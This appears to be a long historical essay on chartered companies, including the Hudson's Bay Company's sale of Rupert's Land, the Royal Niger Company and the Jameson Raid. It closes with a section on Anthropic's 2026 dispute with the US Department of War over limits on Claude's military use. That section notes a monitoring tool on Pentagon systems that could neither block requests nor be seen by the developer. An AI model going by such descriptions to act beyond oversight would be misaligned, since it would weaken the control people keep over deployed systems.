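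Srivastava adds that the EIC provoked the state by claiming sovereignty in its own right. The order of events counts against this being a main cause. In 1773 the government chose not to press the question of who owned Bengal, even though the company desperately needed government money. Parliament affirmed the Crown's sovereignty in the Act of 1813, when the company was in no position to dispute it. If the claim had been the main provocation, ministers would probably have dealt with it first. And the Dutch state took over the whole of the VOC without a comparable dispute.

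The need for money explains the timing of the early steps better than any of these theories, and it also explains why the two takeovers were so different. The British state could take control of the EIC gradually and make India pay for it because the company had Bengal's tax revenue, while the VOC had mostly debts.

### What changed for the people ruled

The same review criticises *Outsourcing Empire* for saying little about the people the companies governed. The Crown's takeover in 1858 changed less for Indians under Company rule than it appeared to in London. The officials and the tax system mostly stayed in place, and the shareholders had had no reason to press for higher taxes since 1833, when Parliament fixed their dividend.

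In the Act of 1833, Parliament declared that no Indian should be barred from the company's service because of religion, birthplace, descent or colour, but it did not require anyone to appoint Indians. Candidates for the civil service later had to sit examinations in London, and the first Indian passed in 1863. No Indian joined the Secretary of State's council until 1907.

The new rulers answered to voters in Britain, who had interests of their own. In 1879, a year of famine and deficit in India, Parliament pressed the Indian government to give up more of its import duties, which British manufacturers disliked. By 1882 the Indian government had abolished nearly all of them. When it needed the money again in the 1890s, it taxed imported cotton and put a matching duty on cloth from Indian mills.

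Dutch rule of Java was no gentler. From 1830 the colonial government made villagers grow coffee, sugar and indigo for export and sent the profits to the Netherlands.

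## The Hudson's Bay Company, which ruled Rupert's Land and sold it, 1670-1870

The Hudson's Bay Company (HBC) had almost the same powers of war and justice as the East India Company (EIC) and kept them twelve years longer, until 1870, but used them very differently. Its territory, Rupert's Land, covered the land whose rivers run into Hudson Bay, about 40 per cent of what is now Canada. For most of two centuries the company governed little of it beyond its own trading posts. Moore (2026) finds in *The HBC Charter Comes Home* that the company fought no wars against its Indigenous trading partners and brought in few settlers in its first 150 years.

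### Why the company did not conquer

Ships could sail through Hudson Bay into the middle of the continent, close to the best beaver country. The company built a few posts at river mouths and waited there. Cree traders and their neighbours trapped beaver, or bought pelts from peoples farther inland, and brought the pelts down by canoe in summer. The Métis historian Olive Dickason suggested that the James Bay Cree had in effect founded the company, because they showed two French traders the advantages of a sea route through the bay. The two men later took the idea to London. The company built almost nothing inland until 1774, and then it chose sites that Indigenous traders had told it about.

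Conquest would have ruined this business. The EIC could tax farmers in Bengal who disliked it, because they couldn't move their fields. The Hudson's Bay Company depended on people who knew the country to trap beaver in winter over a vast area. If it had attacked these hunters, they would have stopped coming to trade, and its own men, who relied on them for much of their meat, would have gone hungry.

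The company was also small. It started with £10,500 of capital and never had the EIC's wealth or parliamentary lobby, according to History Today's *Hudson’s Bay Company*. Even in 1857, when its business stretched to the Pacific, it had 1,200 agents among about 300,000 Indigenous people. Henry Labouchere, the colonial secretary, gave these figures in a debate recorded in Hansard's *Commons Chamber*.

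Finally, the hunters had other buyers, despite the company's royal monopoly. French traders, and later British ones from Montreal, competed for the same furs, so Indigenous traders could compare prices. This competition probably restrained the company more than any principle did. After the company absorbed its main rival in 1821, its governor in North America, George Simpson, imposed prices and conditions on the hunters, in Moore's word, "ruthlessly".

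The peace had exceptions even before then. In 1755 the company's officers at Albany, on James Bay, hanged a Cree leader and two of his sons for killing the men at an inland outpost. But the company did not follow this reprisal with a campaign for land or tribute.

### French attacks on the bay

The company's most dangerous early enemies were French. In 1686, while England and France were at peace, about a hundred men travelled overland from Montreal to James Bay and captured three of the company's posts. In 1697 Pierre Le Moyne d'Iberville, commanding a single French warship, defeated three English ships in the bay and took York Fort, the company's most valuable post. For the next sixteen years the company held only Albany.

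The company recovered the rest of its posts through diplomacy. France gave up the shores of Hudson Bay in the 1713 Treaty of Utrecht, which ended a long European war. The company had played almost no part in that war and could not have retaken the posts alone. It was hardly stronger in 1782, when a French squadron appeared off its large stone fort at Churchill and the governor, who had about forty men, surrendered without firing a shot.

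### Seven Oaks and the merger of 1821

The company's most violent conflict was with other British subjects. In the 1780s merchants in Montreal formed the North West Company, whose traders carried goods to the hunters instead of waiting for them on the coast. The HBC had to follow these traders inland, where the two companies built posts, often within sight of each other.

In 1811 the HBC granted a huge tract around the Red River, in what is now southern Manitoba, to one of its large shareholders, Lord Selkirk, who wanted to settle poor Scottish families there. He received full ownership of the land, subject to extinguishing the Indigenous title, according to the Manitoba Historical Society's *Lord Selkirk’s Deed from the Hudson’s Bay Company*. The colony lay across the North West Company's supply route for pemmican, the dried bison meat and fat that fed its canoe crews. In 1814 the colony's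 governor banned pemmican exports, which angered the North West Company and the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, many of whom lived by hunting bison.

On 19 June 1816 a party of Métis under Cuthbert Grant met Robert Semple, the HBC's governor in the territory, at Seven Oaks, near the settlement. In the fight that followed, the Métis killed Semple and about twenty of his men and lost one of their own. A government commissioner later concluded that someone on Semple's side had almost certainly fired first. Selkirk, already heading west with hired Swiss soldiers, seized the North West Company's main depot and arrested several of its partners.

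The charter offered little guidance for this conflict. It allowed the company to make war only on non-Christians, but let it arrest British subjects who entered Rupert's Land without permission and send them to England. The North West Company's partners said they did not recognise the charter.

Bradford and Connors (2020) argue in *The Making of a Company Colony* that this struggle changed how the HBC's directors saw the company. Before 1810 they had claimed only economic privileges, and had done so timidly. By 1815 they were claiming legal and political authority over Rupert's Land and had approved a settler colony. They presented the company to the British government as the Crown's loyal local administration, because they needed ministers to back them against Montreal. The EIC's directors, by contrast, sometimes claimed to be sovereign in their own right. This account explains the timing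 better than the older view that the HBC cared only about its accounts, but the two are compatible, since the directors began to claim authority to govern when a competitor was costing them money.

The government pressed the companies to unite to stop the violence, and they merged in 1821 under the HBC's name. The Crown then gave the enlarged company a twenty-one-year licence for exclusive trade in the lands beyond Rupert's Land, as far as the Pacific, and renewed it in 1838. The company now held Rupert's Land under a permanent charter and traded beyond it under a licence that could expire.

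### The company's court at Red River

At Red River the company had to govern people who were not its employees. It took the colony back from Selkirk's family in the 1830s and ran it through an appointed council. From 1835 a court sat regularly, and in 1839 the company appointed Adam Thom, a Scottish-born lawyer from Montreal, as its first professional judge. The settlers had no vote, and the company both prosecuted illegal traders and chose the judges. According to the Manitoba Historical Society's *Some Red River Settlement History*, British troops were at Fort Garry, the company's headquarters there, from 1846 to 1848 because of discontent with this system of justice and tension with the United States over Oregon.

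The year after the troops left, John Ballenden, the company's chief officer at the settlement, arrested Pierre-Guillaume Sayer and three other Métis as they set out on a trading trip. The court tried Sayer on 17 May 1849 for trading furs illegally. The Metis Museum's *The Sayer Trial at Red River 1849* lists Cuthbert Grant, the Métis leader at Seven Oaks and by then a company magistrate, among the judges. About 300 armed Métis gathered outside.

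Sayer admitted handling furs but said he was exchanging presents with relatives, as was the custom. The Canadian Encyclopedia adds that witnesses described the company itself encouraging independent traders near the American border. The jury of seven English speakers and five French speakers found him guilty but recommended mercy because he had honestly believed the Métis were free to trade. Ballenden accepted this, let Sayer go and dropped the charges against the others. The crowd outside celebrated with gunfire and shouts of "Le commerce est libre!"

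The company had won its case, but it never again prosecuted anyone at Red River for breaking the monopoly. It competed on price instead. The monopoly remained law for another twenty years, as the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains points out, but a court without soldiers could not enforce it against an armed community that rejected it.

### The inquiry of 1857

The company's western licence was due to expire in 1859, and in February 1857 Labouchere asked the Commons for a committee to examine everything the company governed. He praised the company's conduct, saying that "the most complete tranquillity and goodwill" prevailed in the British territories while settlers and Indigenous peoples were fighting on the American frontier. John Roebuck, a radical MP who had grown up in Canada, doubted this and recalled the bloodshed of Selkirk's time.

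Neither man thought the company would encourage settlement. Farmers would drive away the animals, so the trade that had given the company a reason to keep the peace also gave it a reason to keep settlers out. Roebuck wanted to fill the territory with colonists before Americans did. The committee recommended that Canada, then a colony along the St Lawrence and the Great Lakes, be allowed to annex nearby land fit for farming.

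Charles II had granted the charter forever, so Parliament could not wait for it to expire, as it could with the EIC's. Critics therefore attacked its validity. In a debate the next year, reported in Hansard, Viscount Bury argued that the charter excluded land belonging to any other Christian ruler, and that French kings had granted much of the region to their own subjects in 1598 and 1627. Roebuck noted that Parliament had once confirmed the company's rights for only a limited term, which implied that those rights had since lapsed.

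Nobody tested these arguments in court. The Crown's law officers had earlier advised that the company's claims were sound, but they relied on the company's own statement of those claims, and its opponents declined to pay for a full hearing. Roebuck concluded that the government should buy the company's rights if it had any and remove the company if it had none.

The government first offered to renew the licence if the company gave up land that Canada needed for settlement, and the company's governor, John Shepherd, was willing to negotiate. But opposition in Parliament was growing, and the licence lapsed in 1859. That ended the company's exclusive trade west of the Rocky Mountains but did not affect Rupert's Land. In 1863 a group of financiers bought control of the company for £1.5 million and resold it to the public, promising profits from land as well as furs. The new shareholders therefore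 expected a good price for the territory.

### The price of Rupert's Land

Three British colonies became the four provinces of the new Dominion of Canada in 1867, and its Parliament immediately asked for the west. The *Rupert's Land Act, 1868 (UK)* allowed the Queen to accept a surrender of the company's lands and powers and transfer them to Canada, at no cost to the British treasury. The Act left open what the company owned by referring throughout to rights "granted or purported to be granted" and defining Rupert's Land as whatever the company held or claimed to hold.

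Two Canadian ministers, George-Étienne Cartier and William McDougall, negotiated in London with the company's governor, Sir Stafford Northcote. The company thought the territory might be worth $40 million, and the United States could have paid that, but the British government would not allow an American sale. The Privy Council (UK)'s *Rupert’s Land and North-Western Territory Order (UK)* sets out the terms they reached in 1869:

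- Canada would pay £300,000, about $1.5 million.
- The company would keep its posts, with up to 50,000 acres around them.
- For fifty years it could claim one-twentieth of the land opened for settlement in the Fertile Belt, the farming country between the American border and the North Saskatchewan River.
- It could go on trading, and Canada could not impose special taxes on it.
- Canada would deal with Indigenous claims to compensation, and the company would have no responsibility for them.

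Canada paid with a loan that Britain guaranteed. Moore says the company drove a hard bargain, while The Canadian Encyclopedia calls the sum a bargain for Canada. The payment was low, but most of the deal's value to the company lay in the land it kept. Library and Archives Canada's *Cultures* puts the company's share of the Fertile Belt at about seven million acres. Even at a dollar an acre, that land would be worth more than four times the payment. HBC shareholders therefore stood to gain from the settlement of the prairies, whereas the EIC's had received a guaranteed income from Indian taxes.

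### The Red River Resistance

The company signed the deed of surrender on 19 November 1869, and Canada was to take possession on 1 December. Nobody had consulted the roughly 12,000 people at Red River, most of them Métis. They learned that the company was selling its rights over the country they lived in, and then Canadian surveyors began measuring land that Métis families already farmed. Few of these families had written titles, so they had good reason to fear that the new government would give their farms to settlers from the east.

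Louis Riel, whose father had helped lead the crowd at Sayer's trial, organised the resistance. In October armed Métis turned back McDougall, Canada's incoming lieutenant-governor, at the border. In November they occupied Fort Garry. The Canadian government refused to complete the transfer until the settlement was peaceful, and withheld the £300,000. McDougall did not know this and proclaimed Canadian rule on 1 December. For a time, Canada had no legal authority to replace the company's collapsed government.

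Riel's supporters set up a provisional government and sent delegates to Ottawa with a list of rights. The delegates secured the Manitoba Act of 1870, under which Red River entered Canada as a province with its own legislature, French and English as official languages, and 1.4 million acres set aside for Métis children. The transfer took effect on 15 July 1870. Riel's government had executed Thomas Scott, a prisoner from Ontario, and outrage there led Ottawa to send troops. Riel fled before they arrived. Over the following years, many Métis lost the promised land through delay and speculation.

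The Métis objected that a company and two governments had arranged their entry into Canada without them, not to joining Canada as such. They succeeded as far as they did because they controlled the only real centre of government in the territory, and Canada could not get an army there until summer.

The First Nations had no part in the sale either. In its 1867 request for the territory, Canada's Parliament had promised to settle their claims according to "equitable principles". Canada signed the first treaty with the Cree and Anishinaabe of southern Manitoba in 1871, and ten more followed by 1921. Canadian officials treated these agreements as surrenders of land, but Indigenous leaders have consistently said that their nations agreed to share it.

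### Real sovereignty or a paper claim

Kent McNeil (1999), in *Sovereignty and the Aboriginal Nations of Rupert’s Land*, argues that the company never owned most of what it sold. His case has four steps:

1. In English law nobody can grant what he does not have, and this includes the king.
2. Charles II did not inherit Rupert's Land, conquer it or obtain it by treaty. He could acquire it only by settlement, which required actual possession, and in 1670 the English had built one small fort there.
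3. The charter was therefore only permission to acquire land in future, by occupying it or buying it from its inhabitants.
4. The company did this at its posts and at Red River. Elsewhere Indigenous nations were still independent in 1870, so the company had nothing there to surrender.

Two court cases support the argument. In 1884 the Privy Council, the empire's highest court of appeal, had to decide where the company's land ended to fix Ontario's boundary. It drew the line well short of the edge of the Hudson Bay watershed. During argument the Lord Chancellor said that the charter had given the company a right to the whole territory "if they were able to make themselves masters of the country", but that the French had occupied part of it first. In 1899 the same court rejected the idea that a charter for the British South Africa Company could by itself make the Crown sovereign in Matabeleland,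 in modern Zimbabwe.

McNeil's argument is weakest where it moves from French possession to Cree possession. The judges of 1884 gave no weight to Indigenous possession, so McNeil must rely on later Canadian decisions that rejected the assumptions of that period. Canadian courts have also held that Britain acquired Rupert's Land by settlement, but have not made clear when. The date matters because, under a 1997 Supreme Court ruling, Indigenous groups claiming title must prove that they alone occupied the land when the Crown became sovereign.

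In a 2011 article on the company before 1763, Cavanagh instead regards it as a company-state with its own kind of sovereignty, because the company, rather than the Crown, had to found Rupert's Land and defend its establishments. This describes the forts reasonably well, since officers governed and punished their men there. It does not show that the company governed the Cree who came to trade.

When the inquiry of 1857 asked George Simpson whether the company exercised any authority over the Indigenous tribes, he answered, "None at all." He had a motive to make the company's rule sound gentle, but the admission weakened its claim to the territory, so he is unlikely to have invented it. He was less reliable about the Métis. He told the committee that their position was no different from that of the tribes, although his own officers had put Sayer on trial eight years earlier.

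McNeil's account of who governed is more convincing for most of the territory. But the charter still had practical effects. British ministers treated it as a valid title against other Europeans, and Canada paid for it and then used the purchase to claim authority over people who had never accepted the company's. The claim became more powerful after the sale because Canada had the police, settlers and railways to enforce it.

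### The shops and the parchment

After losing its territory, the company continued as an ordinary business. It sold its prairie land to settlers and opened its first store in Winnipeg in 1881. In 1884 Queen Victoria gave it a supplemental charter to remove some inconveniences of the first, which had not let the governor resign or shareholders vote by proxy. Over the next century it became one of Canada's best-known department store chains, and in the 1970s it moved its headquarters from Britain to Canada.

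In March 2025 the company filed for protection from its creditors, then closed its stores and sold its assets. These included the original charter, five sheets of vellum that it had kept when it gave its archives to Manitoba. The Weston family, one of Canada's richest, first proposed to buy it for the Canadian Museum of History. The Westons later joined the Thomson family in an $18 million bid that nobody challenged. An Ontario judge approved the sale on 11 December 2025, as Global News (2025) reported.

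The families gave the charter jointly to the Manitoba Museum and the provincial archives in Winnipeg, the Royal Ontario Museum in Toronto, and the Canadian Museum of History. They also gave $5 million for its care and public display, and asked the new owners to consult Indigenous groups, among others, about how to share and display it. By July 2026 the charter was in Manitoba. Phil Fontaine, a former National Chief of the Assembly of First Nations, calls the charter's grant "the land swindle" and thinks the Canadian government should have acquired the document and entrusted it to First Nations.

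## The chartered companies revived for Africa in the 1880s

The British government chartered a company to govern North Borneo eleven years after the Hudson's Bay Company gave up Rupert's Land. It then chartered three more for Africa: the Royal Niger Company in 1886, the Imperial British East Africa Company in 1888 and the British South Africa Company in 1889. Parliament had ended the East India Company's rule only a generation earlier.

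### Cheap empire in a hurry

British ministers wanted to keep rivals out of Africa without paying to govern it. In 1884 a British consul sailed to Cameroon to sign treaties of protection and found that Germany had got there first. Ingimundarson (2022) recounts in *Renting out the Empire* that the Treasury and other departments had been arguing over who should pay. France was meanwhile expanding inland from Senegal. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, hoped that companies would pay for his new colonies too, but found companies willing to do so only for New Guinea and East Africa.

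At a conference in Berlin in 1884-85, the powers agreed that a state claiming a new stretch of African coast must notify the others and keep enough authority there to protect existing rights. This rule of "effective occupation" covered only coasts, but governments soon applied the same argument to the interior. The conference also left Britain responsible for free navigation on the lower Niger, which would require boats and officials. The British government had already balked at spending £3,750 a year on a small administration there. The National African Company, a trading firm, had boats, stations and some 1,500 employees on the river.

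### The Niger charter and its treaties

George Goldie, who ran this firm, had entered the palm oil trade in the 1870s, when falling prices in Europe were ruining the British merchants on the Niger. He concluded that only a monopoly could force African producers to accept lower prices. He merged the British firms, bought out the last French firm two weeks before the Berlin conference, and then went to Berlin as an adviser to the British delegation.

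Goldie spent more than a year bargaining for a charter. Sir Julian Pauncefote, the senior Foreign Office official, wanted the government to control the company's administration. Goldie wanted the Crown to recognise powers that he said African rulers had already ceded to the firm, and he threatened to sell them to France. The threat was probably a bluff. The government's legal expert then advised that Pauncefote's scheme would need an Act of Parliament, which a minority government could not risk. In July 1886 Goldie got roughly the charter he had asked for, and the firm became the Royal Niger Company.

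The Royal Niger Company eventually held 396 treaties. In one standard form, the signatories agreed to "cede the whole of our territory" for ever, in return for the benefits of dealing with the company. In another, they promised to deal with outsiders only through it. John Dillon, an Irish MP who read these forms to the Commons in 1899, called them waste paper, according to Hansard's *Royal Niger Company Bill*. The Lord Chancellor had doubted in 1885 whether the rulers who signed had any right to give away their people's sovereignty. The treaties still gave Britain a claim against France and Germany.

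### A monopoly the charter forbade

The older charters had granted monopolies. The Niger charter prohibited one but let the company charge duties to cover the cost of governing. The company paid these duties to itself, while for its competitors they were a real expense. Competitors also had to buy licences and enter through the company's chosen port.

As a result, according to company accounts that Dillon quoted, other traders' payments in import duties fell from £998 in 1887 to £232 ten years later, and their payments in export duties fell from £1,335 to nothing. Goldie never gave ministers accounts that separated the cost of ruling from the cost of trading, so they could not tell whether the duties were higher than the charter allowed.

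The company governed little beyond the riverbanks. Africans educated in mission schools, many of them from Sierra Leone, managed most of its stations. It had its own army, the Royal Niger Constabulary, in which British officers commanded Yoruba and Hausa soldiers.

### The Brass revolt, 1895

The company's rules did the most harm to the Nembe kingdom in the Niger Delta, whose merchants the British called Brassmen after their port. These merchants had long carried palm oil from upriver to the coast. The rules made them foreigners in their old markets because their kingdom lay in a neighbouring British protectorate. They had to pay £150 a year for licences and reach the company's port at Akassa through a creek that was very shallow at low tide. Many smuggled instead, and company soldiers fired on their canoes.

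The Nembe king, Frederick Koko, was a former mission schoolteacher who had returned to his people's religion. Before dawn on 29 January 1895, he attacked Akassa with 31 war canoes and more than 1,000 men. The company's chief agent had dismissed a warning the day before. The attackers killed 24 employees, took about 70 prisoners and wrecked the workshops. Koko had ordered his men to spare British people who did not work for the company, and told British officials that he had no quarrel with the Queen. But he also had many of the prisoners killed and eaten in a religious rite, which split his own chiefs and ended any chance of a lenient settlement.

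The company could not attack Nembe alone, because the kingdom was under the government's protection. In February a joint force of the Royal Navy, protectorate troops and the company's soldiers burned half the capital. Ministers had chartered the company to avoid spending money on the Niger, but were now fighting a war to protect its monopoly. The historian John Flint thought Nembe's punishment extraordinarily light. Ingimundarson disagrees, citing the British consul-general's report that hundreds had died. Sir John Kirk, whom the government sent to investigate, could get the Nembe only temporary access to their old trade route.

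### The price of the Niger

Joseph Chamberlain, who became colonial secretary in 1895, was willing to spend public money in West Africa. In 1897 the company defeated the emirates of Bida and Ilorin with its own troops, but it could not dislodge a French force at Boussa, farther up the Niger. Chamberlain raised a new government army, the West African Frontier Force, and kept Goldie off the committee that decided policy. France gave up Boussa by treaty in June 1898.

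The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, told the Treasury on 15 June 1899 that he wanted to end the company's rule. The two sides agreed terms within about two weeks, according to *Europe and Africa*, and the government took over on 1 January 1900. The price was £865,000, including £300,000 for the company's losses on administration and £150,000 for buildings, steamers and other property that its own books valued at £113,282.

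Dillon called the loss bogus because the company had used its powers of government to make about £500,000 from trade over the same eleven years. He had a strong case, since the duties that kept competitors out were part of the administration the Commons was being asked to pay for. The Commons rejected his proposal to pay £400,000 instead. The company kept its trading stations and the best landing sites on the river. Lever Brothers, the soap manufacturer, bought it for £8 million in 1920.

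### Rhodes's company and the war of 1893

Cecil Rhodes had made his fortune in South African diamonds and gold. In October 1888 his agents obtained a mining concession from Lobengula, king of the Ndebele, in what is now Zimbabwe. They promised him 1,000 rifles, 100,000 cartridges and £100 a month. The concession covered minerals, not land or government, and Lobengula soon tried to repudiate it. In October 1889 the British government nevertheless used it as the basis for a charter that let Rhodes's British South Africa Company make treaties, keep police and govern. The Crown could revise these powers after 25 years and every ten years after that.

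The company's settlers occupied Mashonaland, the eastern part of the country, in 1890 but found little gold. In 1893 its administrator there, a doctor named Leander Starr Jameson, used an Ndebele raid on the Shona as grounds for war. He promised each volunteer a farm of about 6,000 acres, gold claims and a share of captured cattle. His men, armed with Maxim machine guns, took Lobengula's capital, Bulawayo, within weeks. According to Parsons's *Khama and Jameson*, the company claimed the victory for itself, although imperial troops and the soldiers of Khama, ruler of the Bangwato, had fought Lobengula's army in the south.

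### The plan to take Johannesburg

Rhodes next turned to the Transvaal, which had the richest goldfield in the world. It was an independent republic of Boers, farmers of Dutch descent. Its president, Paul Kruger, taxed the Uitlanders, the mostly British immigrants who worked the mines, but gave few of them the vote. Rhodes was by now prime minister of the Cape Colony as well as head of the company. He and his partner Alfred Beit paid for a plot with leading Uitlanders in Johannesburg. The Uitlanders would start a rising with smuggled rifles, Jameson would ride in with the company's police to support them, and the British high commissioner would arrive to mediate.

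Jameson needed a base near the Transvaal border, in the Bechuanaland Protectorate (now Botswana), which London had promised to the company. Khama and two other rulers travelled to Britain in 1895 to oppose the transfer, and spoke in chapels and town halls around the country. In November Chamberlain let them keep most of their land under the Crown but gave the company a strip along the border, officially for a railway. Jameson assembled his men at Pitsani.

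He also carried an undated letter from the Johannesburg leaders, begging him to rescue women and children. They had written it weeks in advance.

### Four days in the Transvaal

The plotters in Johannesburg had too few rifles and could not agree whether to rise under the British flag. On 26 December 1895 Rhodes's brother Frank telegraphed that it was "absolutely necessary to postpone flotation", their code for the rising. Jameson went anyway on the 29th, probably hoping to force them to act. Fitzpatrick, secretary to the Johannesburg plotters, writes in *The Invasion* that only about 480 men left the Protectorate, not the 700 reported in newspapers, and that many of the police refused to go. Those who asked whether they were under the Queen's orders were told they would be fighting for the supremacy of the British flag.

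Jameson's men failed to cut the telegraph line to Pretoria, so Kruger's government knew about the invasion almost at once. Jameson ignored the high commissioner's order to turn back. Leaders in Johannesburg made a truce with Kruger and sent no help. Boer riflemen surrounded the column at Doornkop, a few hours' ride from the city, and it surrendered on 2 January 1896.

### What London knew

Chamberlain publicly condemned the raid as soon as he heard of it, and always denied having known of it beforehand. He certainly knew that a rising was likely. Parsons reports that Chamberlain got a message to Rhodes on 7 November to "delay fireworks for a fortnight", and judges him a complicit but unenthusiastic party to the plan.

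Jeeves stresses in *Raiding the Raid* that the plan and the raid were different things. Chamberlain could have known that company police were waiting on the border to support a rising without expecting them to invade if there was no rising. This reading fits the evidence best. Even on this reading, a minister gave a company land that he had reason to think it might use as a base for intervening in a foreign state.

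A Commons committee investigated the Jameson Raid in 1897. In testimony recorded in a press report, *The Jameson Raid*, Rhodes said that the high commissioner had known about the movement in Johannesburg but not about Jameson's preparations. The committee cleared Chamberlain. But Rhodes's solicitor, Bourchier Hawksley, refused to hand over some of the telegrams between Rhodes and his London agents, and the committee did not make him. Chamberlain had read them a year earlier, according to a motion of protest in Hansard. The Commons rejected the motion by a large majority. Many people suspected that Rhodes and the government were protecting each other.

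### Light punishments and a surviving charter

Kruger sent the raiders to Britain for trial. Jameson was sentenced to fifteen months in prison and served about five. He was a popular hero by then, partly because the German emperor had congratulated Kruger on defeating him. In 1904 he became prime minister of the Cape. A Transvaal court sentenced four of the Johannesburg leaders to death, but they went free after paying fines of £25,000 each.

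Rhodes resigned as prime minister and left the company's board, but nobody prosecuted him, and he rejoined the board in 1898. According to an MP's summary in Hansard, the committee found that he had organised an armed insurrection against a neighbouring government and deceived both the high commissioner and his own directors.

The finding that Rhodes had deceived his board made it easier to spare the company, since its shareholders could claim innocence. Chamberlain had also set the limits of the inquiry in advance. In his motion, also in Hansard, he asked the committee what changes were desirable in governing the company's territories, which assumed that the company would stay. The missing telegrams may have given Rhodes some hold over Chamberlain, though nobody has proved that the two men made a bargain.

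Cost probably better explains why ministers kept the charter. Jameson had taken most of the company's police to the Transvaal, and in March 1896 the Ndebele rose against the seizure of their land and cattle and the company's use of forced labour. The Shona followed in June. Britain had to send troops, and the fighting lasted into late 1897. If ministers had revoked the charter, they would have had to pay for a country at war. Instead, they put an imperial officer in charge of the company's forces, and in 1898 they added a resident commissioner to report on how the company governed.

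### How company rule ended in Rhodesia

In 1914 the British government renewed the British South Africa Company's powers for ten years. By then white settlers held a majority on the legislative council and wanted the company's rule to end. In 1918 the Privy Council ruled that unsold land in Southern Rhodesia belonged to the Crown, though the company could recover the losses it had made by governing. After the ruling, shareholders had little reason to continue governing the territory.

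In 1922 Southern Rhodesia's almost entirely white electorate voted for self-government over joining South Africa. Britain annexed the territory in September 1923, and the Colonial Office took over Northern Rhodesia (now Zambia) in April 1924. The British South Africa Company received £3.75 million and kept its mineral rights. Dillon had warned in 1899 that the payment to the Royal Niger Company would set a precedent for compensating the British South Africa Company for its losses, though he expected it to claim £10 million.

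### Shorter lives

| Company | Chartered | Rule ended | What the owners received |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIC | 1600 | 1858 | 10.5% a year until 1874, then £200 for each £100 of stock |
| VOC | 1602 | 1799 | Nothing for their shares; the state took over the debts |
| HBC | 1670 | 1870 | £300,000 and a twentieth of the best farmland |
| Royal Niger | 1886 | 1900 | Regular dividends, then £865,000 |
| Imperial British East Africa | 1888 | 1895 | £250,000, after the company ran out of money |
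| British South Africa | 1889 | 1923-24 | No dividend while it ruled, then £3.75 million |

In *Outsourcing Empire*, Phillips and Sharman attribute the new companies' weakness to the strength of the states behind them. Governments no longer wanted to share the powers of war and diplomacy, and could take them back at will. The companies' low standing supports this explanation. German naval officers would not salute the head of the New Guinea Company, a former vice-admiral, because he worked for a private firm, according to a story from the book that Linda Colley repeats in her London Review of Books review.

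The Niger case fits the explanation fairly well. Once Chamberlain had money and troops, he ended the company's rule within a few years, and Goldie could bargain only over the price. But in 1897 Goldie refused a Foreign Office request to send his soldiers farther up the river, and the government had to accept his answer.

The British South Africa Company does not fit this pattern well. It invaded a foreign country, provoked a rebellion and needed imperial troops to survive. Ministers could have taken back its powers, but they left it in charge for another 27 years because they did not want to bear the expense. State control was also not the main weakness of every company. The East Africa Company had less capital than Goldie's Royal Niger Company, relied on a limited supply of ivory and had no great river on which it could control trade.

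The revival also shows that states could go back to using companies to govern distant places after learning to do it themselves. Britain was far stronger in 1886 than in 1600, but it chartered companies for much the same reasons, since it wanted to forestall a rival and its treasury was unwilling to pay. A company's power could also pass to someone other than the state that had chartered it. In Southern Rhodesia it went to the settlers, whose government declared independence from Britain in 1965 to avoid majority rule.

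## A present-day case: Anthropic and the US government, 2025-2026

Some writers compare the largest AI developers with the East India Company, although no state has chartered an AI developer and none of these firms governs territory or keeps soldiers. In 2026 one of the largest, Anthropic, fought the US government over who decides how the military may use Claude, its family of large language models. These AI systems learn from enormous quantities of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks with little supervision. The two sides agree on most of the facts, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

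### Claude on government systems

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a set of versions built for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The department's security agency vetted Anthropic for eighteen months and gave it a Top Secret clearance so it could support classified projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

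Anthropic's rules for the military were looser than its rules for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas explains that Claude could in principle identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the strike by itself.

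The company could enforce these limits only through its contracts. Once Claude was running on Pentagon systems, Anthropic could not read officers' requests, change the model or switch it off. A monitoring tool scored requests for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. If the Pentagon had violated either of the limits, the company would probably have heard about it only from someone else.

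### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

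Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft clauses for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Their emails stayed polite, but the dispute was becoming public through leaks to the press and a long essay in which Amodei called for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled surveillance and autonomous weapons.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

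Congress passed that Act in 1950, and it lets a president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of others. It is the only tool in the dispute that could have compelled Anthropic to supply anything. It is unclear whether the Act could also force a company to sell software on terms the company does not offer, and Hegseth chose the designation instead. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger.

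Amodei answered on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

### From a social media post to a formal ban

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that relied on it had six months to stop. He threatened to use his full powers against the company, with "major civil and criminal consequences", if it did not help during those months. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", a ban that would have covered even a defence contractor that used Claude only to answer customers' questions.

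The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael finished a four-page risk memorandum on Monday 2 March, Hegseth signed the determination on the 3rd, and Anthropic received notice on the 4th. The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted in an earlier order that the government had never before applied this label to an American company.

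On the morning of 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as hostile in his memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

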